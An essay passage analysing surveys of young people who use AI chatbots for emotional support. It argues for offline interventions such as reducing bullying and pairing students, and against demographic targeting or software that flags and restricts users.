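Surgo Health argues against blanket approaches and calls for strategies that suit the different groups, strengthen offline support and make AI complement human relationships. In *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, MacPhee and Sgaier, who run the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, likewise ask when AI is an endpoint for a struggling young person and when it could lead to care.

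The survey supports the idea that young people's needs differ, but it can't show that measures tailored to those needs would work better than universal ones. Reports of how many respondents had used AI for support also conflict. Surgo Health says that 12% of those with mental health struggles had, while the Jed Foundation says that 12% of all the young people surveyed had. If the Jed Foundation is right, this use is considerably more common.

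It would also be difficult to apply the groups to individuals, because OpenAI doesn't have the answers about stress, adversity and support that Surgo Health had. Using demographic characteristics instead would be a mistake. Surgo Health found that Black users of AI were more likely to be optimistic "skill-builders", yet YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, a repost of a news article on the survey, reports that 18% of Black youth used AI at least weekly for emotional support, compared with 6% of White youth. A measure based on ethnicity would misjudge many people whichever finding it relied on.

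The groups are more useful for deciding what to offer offline. According to YouthREX, young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in the "emotionally entangled" group. A school can act against bullying without reading anyone's chats or knowing who uses Character.AI. Reducing bullying would be worth doing even if it turned out not to cause chatbot use.

Some experimental evidence also supports connecting people with each other instead of building better chatbots. In Li and Dunn's trial, texting a fellow student eased loneliness, but texting a supportive chatbot didn't. A university could pair up first-year students who want to take part, and a youth centre could do something similar for teenagers, without either having to detect who is isolated.

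Wrongly identifying someone as isolated also does less harm when the response is an offline service. If a teacher wrongly thinks a girl is isolated and invites her to join the drama club, she can say no, or go and enjoy it. If software makes the same mistake and tells her parents or cuts off her chatbot, she loses some privacy or a source of comfort. A detector that is right 47% of the time might be good enough for sending invitations, but not for restricting what someone can do or reporting them to their parents.
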